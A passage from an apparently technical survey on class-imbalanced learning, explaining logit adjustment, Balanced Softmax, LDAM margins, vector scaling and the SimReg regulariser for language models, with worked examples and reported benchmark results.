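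The evidence on rare tokens themselves is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of common tokens among the ten nearest neighbours of each rare token's embedding rose only from 14.9% to 15.6%, and they did not report the loss on rare tokens. The loss-based version also does not distinguish avoidable loss from unavoidable loss. A token whose loss is one nat higher is 148 times as likely to be chosen, even if the extra nat arises entirely because the text is unpredictable.

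## Adjusting logits and margins by class frequency

A network trained with the plain loss on skewed data is biased toward frequent classes, because they are more often the right answer in that data. Logit adjustment removes this bias by shifting each class's logit by an amount based on its frequency. Margin losses instead require a wider gap between the correct logit and the others when the correct class is rare.

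### Dividing out the training frequencies

Bayes' rule relates the probability of class $c$ for an input $x$ to the class's share of the data, $\pi_c$:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid c)\,\pi_c}{\sum_d P(x\mid d)\,\pi_d}$$

Here $P(x\mid c)$ is how likely an example of class $c$ is to look like this input. If all classes were equally common, the shares would cancel and only $P(x\mid c)$ would matter. Dividing the original probability by $\pi_c$ therefore gives the prediction suited to equally common classes:

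$$P_{\text{bal}}(c\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\pi_c}$$

This means subtracting $\log\pi_c$ from each logit. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues show in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) that picking the class with the highest adjusted logit gives the best possible average recall, provided the network's original probabilities are correct. Researchers were already using this correction with simpler classifiers in the 1990s.

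Suppose that 99% of training examples belong to a common class and 1% to a rare one, and that the network gives an input a 20% chance of belonging to the rare class. Dividing each class's probability by its frequency gives 0.20/0.01 = 20 for the rare class and 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 for the common class. Rescaling these scores to sum to 1 gives the rare class a probability of about 96%.

### After training or inside the loss

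Menon and colleagues describe two ways to apply the adjustment, with a coefficient $\tau$ that sets its strength. The post-hoc version trains the network with the plain loss and then predicts the class with the highest value of

$$z_c-\tau\log\pi_c$$

The other version puts the adjustment into the training loss, with the opposite sign:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{z_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c+\tau\log\pi_c}}$$

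At test time, this network predicts the class with the highest $z_c$, without any offset.

The signs differ because training has to fit the skewed data, but the prediction should not reflect that skew. In the example, the log odds of the rare class are $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.4$. The post-hoc version learns this value and then subtracts the frequency term, $\log(0.01/0.99)=-4.6$, which gives 3.2, or a probability of 96%. The other version adds −4.6 during training, so the network's own logits have to contribute 3.2 to bring the total to −1.4. Removing the offset at prediction leaves the same 3.2.

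In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) independently derived the in-loss version with $\tau=1$ and called it Balanced Softmax. They multiply each $e^{z_c}$ by the class size $n_c$ instead of the class frequency, which gives the same loss because the total number of examples cancels.

The offset also changes how training begins. For an untrained network with identical features for every input, Zhu and colleagues calculated that the first update is proportional to $n_c-N/C$, which lowers the logits of rare classes. With Balanced Softmax, each class starts with probability $\pi_c$ instead of $1/C$, so the first update is proportional to $n_c-N\pi_c$, which is zero for every class. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the class frequencies in its first steps.

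Using both versions at once would correct for frequency twice. In the example, this would raise the rare class from 20% to 99.96%. Combining class-balanced sampling with Balanced Softmax carries a similar risk, because the sampling already equalises the classes. However, the double correction is not always harmful. When Ren and colleagues used this combination to retrain the last layer on data with an imbalance ratio of 200, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 45.1% to 42.0% but raised it on CIFAR-10-LT from 78.6% to 80.6%.

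### When equal frequencies are the wrong target

An adjusted classifier labels an input as rare whenever its probability of being rare was above 1% before the adjustment. This rule is best if the two classes are equally common where the classifier is used. If the ratio there is still 99:1, the input in the example has only a 20% chance of being rare, so labeling it rare is wrong 80% of the time.

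Such a rule can still make sense if some errors are worse than others. A threshold of 1% minimises the expected loss when missing a rare case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in screening for a dangerous disease. The correction can also target frequencies in between. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes a general form that replaces the training frequencies with any chosen test frequencies. If one case in ten is rare where the classifier is used, the correction raises the 20% to 73%.

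A language model is meant to match natural text, so there is no shift in token frequencies to correct. In the Zipf example, the model that predicts from token frequencies alone would give every token the same probability after full post-hoc adjustment, and its average loss would rise from 7.6 to 10.8 nats. A better model would still use the context, but it would greatly overpredict rare tokens. Keeping the in-loss offset when generating text would avoid this. The offset would then act only as a starting value for the output biases, and the model would still learn the natural frequencies.

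### Accuracy depends on the original probabilities

Menon and colleagues compared the two versions against the plain loss and τ-normalisation of the weight vectors. The table shows average test recall in per cent. Both CIFAR sets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.8 | 38.4 | 46.9 | 61.3 |
| τ-normalisation, best strength | 78.5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 65.9 |
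| Post-hoc adjustment, $\tau=1$ | 77.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 66.0 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, best $\tau$ | 80.9 | 42.1 | 50.4 | 66.2 |
| Adjustment in the loss, $\tau=1$ | 77.7 | 43.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 |

Post-hoc adjustment achieves most of the improvement without further training, which supports the view that plain training on skewed data already produces useful features. It performs only slightly better than well-tuned τ-normalisation, and no better on ImageNet-LT. But τ-normalisation only works if frequent classes have longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern after training with gradient descent and momentum, but with Adam the lengths were either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rare classes. Logit adjustment doesn't depend on this pattern because it uses the class counts directly.

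The adjustment depends on the network's probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the network gives the rare class 0.1% when the true probability is 20%. Full adjustment ($\tau=1$) raises this to only 9%, so the prediction stays wrong. Doubling the coefficient to $\tau=2$ raises it to 91%. This picks the same class as halving all logits, which makes the network less confident, and then applying the full adjustment. Tuning $\tau$ raised recall by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT but by less than half a point on the other datasets.

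*Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the training frequencies with the average probability that the trained model gives to each class. The two can differ a lot for rare classes. This change raised the accuracy of models trained with existing long-tail methods by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.4 to 1.7 points on iNaturalist.

Bayes' rule also assumes that $P(x\mid c)$ is the same in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this assumption for tail classes, whose training examples are too few to reliably show what the test examples will look like.

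### Margins that depend on class size

The in-loss adjustment can also be written as a requirement on the gaps between logits:

$$\ell=\log\Big[1+\sum_{c\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau}e^{z_c-z_y}\Big]$$

If the correct class is 100 times rarer than a competitor, its logit needs an extra lead of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to achieve the same loss against that competitor.

Cao and colleagues had earlier derived margins from their bound on each class's error. Apart from a smaller term, the bound for class $j$ is proportional to $1/(\gamma_j\sqrt{n_j})$, where $\gamma_j$ is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit on the class's training examples. With two classes, moving the decision boundary increases one margin at the other's expense, so the best boundary minimises

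$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}\qquad\text{with }\gamma_1+\gamma_2\text{ fixed}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma_j\propto n_j^{-1/4}$. A class of 50 pictures should therefore have a margin 3.2 times as large as a class of 5,000. The LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin) loss subtracts $\Delta_y=K/n_y^{1/4}$ from the correct logit during training, where $K$ is a constant to tune. The network must then raise the correct logit by that much more. The feature and weight vectors have length one, so the network can't do this just by making them longer. Unlike logit adjustment, LDAM requires the correct class to lead every other class by the same extra amount, whether the other class is frequent or rare.

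Cao and colleagues combine the LDAM loss with deferred reweighting, which adds class weights only when the learning rate drops, because reweighting early in training gave worse features. They tested the combination on film reviews after removing 90% of the negative ones. The error on negative reviews was 71% with the plain loss, 42% with inverse-frequency weights from the start and 31% with the combination. The error on positive reviews rose from 2.9% with the plain loss to 4.9% with the combination.

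On iNaturalist, average recall was 57.1% with the plain loss. Deferred reweighting alone raised it to 63.7%, almost as much as LDAM's margins alone (64.6%), and the two together gave 68.0%. Menon and colleagues note that this combination beats their adjusted loss on iNaturalist but does worse on the two CIFAR sets.

Compared with the plain loss, LDAM raised average recall by 5.8 points on ImageNet-LT in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but lowered it by 1.5 points on Places-LT and 3.9 points on iNaturalist. Menon and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, LDAM does not in general lead to the best average recall if the classes overlap, while both logit adjustment and inverse-frequency weights do.

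The fourth root does not reliably give the best strength either. Ren and colleagues used a similar bound to derive an adjusted softmax that multiplies each $e^{z_c}$ by $n_c^{1/4}$, and compared it with Balanced Softmax, which uses $n_c$. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200, accuracy was 71.2% with the plain loss, 71.6% with the fourth root and 79.0% with Balanced Softmax. They suggest the bound may not be tight.

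### Additive and multiplicative adjustments late in training

Adding a constant to a logit has less and less effect as the logits grow. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, study what happens when training continues long after the network has classified every training example correctly. They compare additive offsets $o_c$ with multiplicative factors $s_c$ and combine both in one loss, which they call vector scaling:

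$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s_y z_y+o_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c z_c+o_c}}$$

The small example used for class weights also shows the difference. It has a frequent example at $x=-1$, a rare one at $x=+1$ and a logit of $wx+b$ for the rare class. An additive adjustment for a 99:1 ratio puts the boundary at $-4.6/w$, so the boundary moves back toward the midpoint as $w$ grows, as it did with class weights.

A multiplicative adjustment keeps the boundary off-centre. In the two-class version, $s_y$ scales the logit difference for examples of class $y$. If $s$ is 1 for the frequent class and 0.5 for the rare one, the rare example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. As $w$ grows, the boundary approaches −0.33, which is twice as far from the rare example as from the frequent one. Kini and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on any linearly separable data. In the limit, the ratio of the margins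 equals the inverse ratio of the factors, and neither offsets nor class weights have an effect.

The same factors are harmful at the start of training. When all logits are zero, the gradient for an example is proportional to $s_y$, so a factor of 0.5 on the rare class acts like halving its class weight. Kini and colleagues therefore add offsets to speed up early learning. On CIFAR-10-LT, training accuracy after 200 epochs was about 93% with multiplicative factors alone and 97% with offsets added. Test accuracy was also better with offsets at that point, but by epoch 300 the two versions were nearly equal, as the theory predicts.

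The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets for models trained on data with an imbalance ratio of 100. In the step versions, half the classes have many training examples and half have few.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Multiplicative factors | 79.6 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
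| Additive offsets | 80.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Both | 80.8 | 79.1 | 43.5 | 46.5 |

Additive offsets outperformed multiplicative factors in all four cases, so the offsets' weakness late in training may matter little at normal training lengths. The advantage of using both is at most 0.9 points. Some of that may come from tuning, because the combined loss includes the additive and multiplicative losses as special cases, and Kini and colleagues chose the settings on the same images they used to report results.

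*Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) warns that multiplicative factors can also be counterproductive under extreme skew. With such skew, the network gets many rare examples wrong, and a factor below one makes those errors look smaller.

### Tuning the strength on finite data

Bayes' rule supports a coefficient of one if the network learns the true probabilities, which would take unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues study what happens to the in-loss version with other values. They tried six coefficients on Places-LT, with these results (recall in per cent):

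| Coefficient | Head, training | Tail, training | Head, test | Medium, test | Tail, test | All, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 35.5 | 28.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| 1.2 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| 1.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| 1.4 | 79.6 | 88.0 | 33.1 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| 1.5 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| 1.6 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

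Raising the coefficient from 1.1 to 1.6 increases tail recall on new pictures by 9 points and lowers head recall by 4.3 points. The average is highest at 1.3, but only 0.03 points higher than at 1.2, while repeated runs at the chosen setting varied by about 0.45 points. The choice between these values therefore depends more on how much head recall someone is willing to lose than on the average.

At an adjustment strength of 1.6, the network recognises new head and tail pictures almost equally well, but it fits the tail training pictures 10 points better than the head ones. This reversal of the training gap offsets the tail's larger generalisation gap. The stronger adjustment has shifted errors towards head classes, but tail recall is still about two thirds lower on test pictures than on training pictures.

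Zhu and colleagues then compared Balanced Softmax with the coefficient they selected for each dataset. The table shows test recall for head classes, tail classes and all classes, in that order. The LVIS dataset consists of objects cut out of photographs and has an imbalance ratio of 50,550.

| Dataset | Plain loss | Balanced Softmax | Selected coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 66.0 / 8.8 / 44.9 | 62.1 / 29.4 / 51.1 | 61.1 / 32.9 / 51.6 |
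| Places-LT | 38.5 / 3.5 / 22.7 | 36.7 / 18.5 / 29.4 | 34.2 / 24.2 / 30.1 |
| iNaturalist | 75.3 / 60.0 / 64.7 | 69.3 / 69.6 / 69.4 | 70.7 / 70.1 / 70.2 |
| LVIS | 45.5 / 0.3 / 18.9 | 43.0 / 2.4 / 24.3 | 40.9 / 3.3 / 25.0 |

Balanced Softmax provided most of the improvement, and tuning added only 0.5 to 0.8 points to the average. But on the most skewed version of CIFAR-10-LT, tuning raised the average from 79.0% to 81.4% and tail recall from 71.4% to 81.9%. On the CIFAR-100-LT sets, the gain was at most half a point. The selected coefficients also lowered the model imbalance level on every dataset. The value for Places-LT was chosen for having the best test recall, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

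Test recall no longer differs between frequent and rare classes on iNaturalist, but on LVIS, where some classes have only one training image, the network still recognises only about one in 30 images from rare classes.

Better features can improve head and tail classes together. Zhu and colleagues combined Balanced Softmax with a form of contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. On ImageNet-LT, head recall rose from 62.1% to 66.0% and tail recall from 29.4% to 36.3%. Raising the coefficient above one in this network increased tail recall by another 3.6 points but lowered head recall by 1.5 points.

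### Separating token representations in language models

SimReg, by Sun and colleagues, adds contrastive learning to language-model pretraining. It is motivated partly by how skewed token frequencies are, with about 2% of the vocabulary occurring extremely often in their sample of a billion tokens. The method acts on the vector $e_i$ from which the model predicts the next token at position $i$, and doesn't adjust the logits directly.

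Within each sequence, positions with the same correct next token form a positive group $\mathcal P_i$, which also includes position $i$ itself. All other positions form the negative group $\mathcal N_i$. The extra loss compares their similarities:

$$L_i^{\text{sim}}=\log\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}e^{\cos(e_i,e_j)/T}-\log\sum_{j\in\mathcal P_i}e^{\cos(e_i,e_j)/T}$$

Here $\cos(e_i,e_j)$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $T=0.01$ makes the loss depend mostly on the most similar pairs. Sun and colleagues pass the result through a smooth function with positive output, multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the usual cross-entropy loss. With cross-entropy alone, the vectors of different tokens separate early in training and then hardly move further apart. SimReg increases the average angle between them from about 61 to 74 degrees.

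Sun and colleagues argue that this widens the gap between the correct logit and the others, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. They trained the smallest model on 13 billion tokens and the others on 52 billion. The table shows perplexity on new text, with the best coefficient for each model size, and the average score on nine benchmarks.

| Weights | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, SimReg | Benchmarks, plain | Benchmarks, SimReg |
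|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 15.06 | 14.25 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.72 | 10.41 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 billion | 9.70 | 9.44 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.99 | 8.78 | 51.5 | 52.7 |

The improvement in loss shrank from 0.055 nats in the smallest model to 0.024 in the largest, while the benchmark gain stayed at about one point. For models with at least 1.3 billion weights, SimReg reached the plain model's final training loss at least 30% faster. In the largest model, it increased memory use by only 0.5% and hardly changed the time per step.

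It is unclear how much of this improvement reaches rare tokens, because Sun and colleagues do not report losses by token frequency. The loss also has fewer examples of rare tokens to pull together. Each sequence has 2,048 tokens, so under Zipf's law only the 90 or so most frequent tokens would appear at least twice in an average sequence. When a token appears only once, its positive group contains only itself, so the loss can only push its vector away from the others. Rare names often recur within a document, which would help, but a word that appears once per document would not benefit from its occurrences in other documents.
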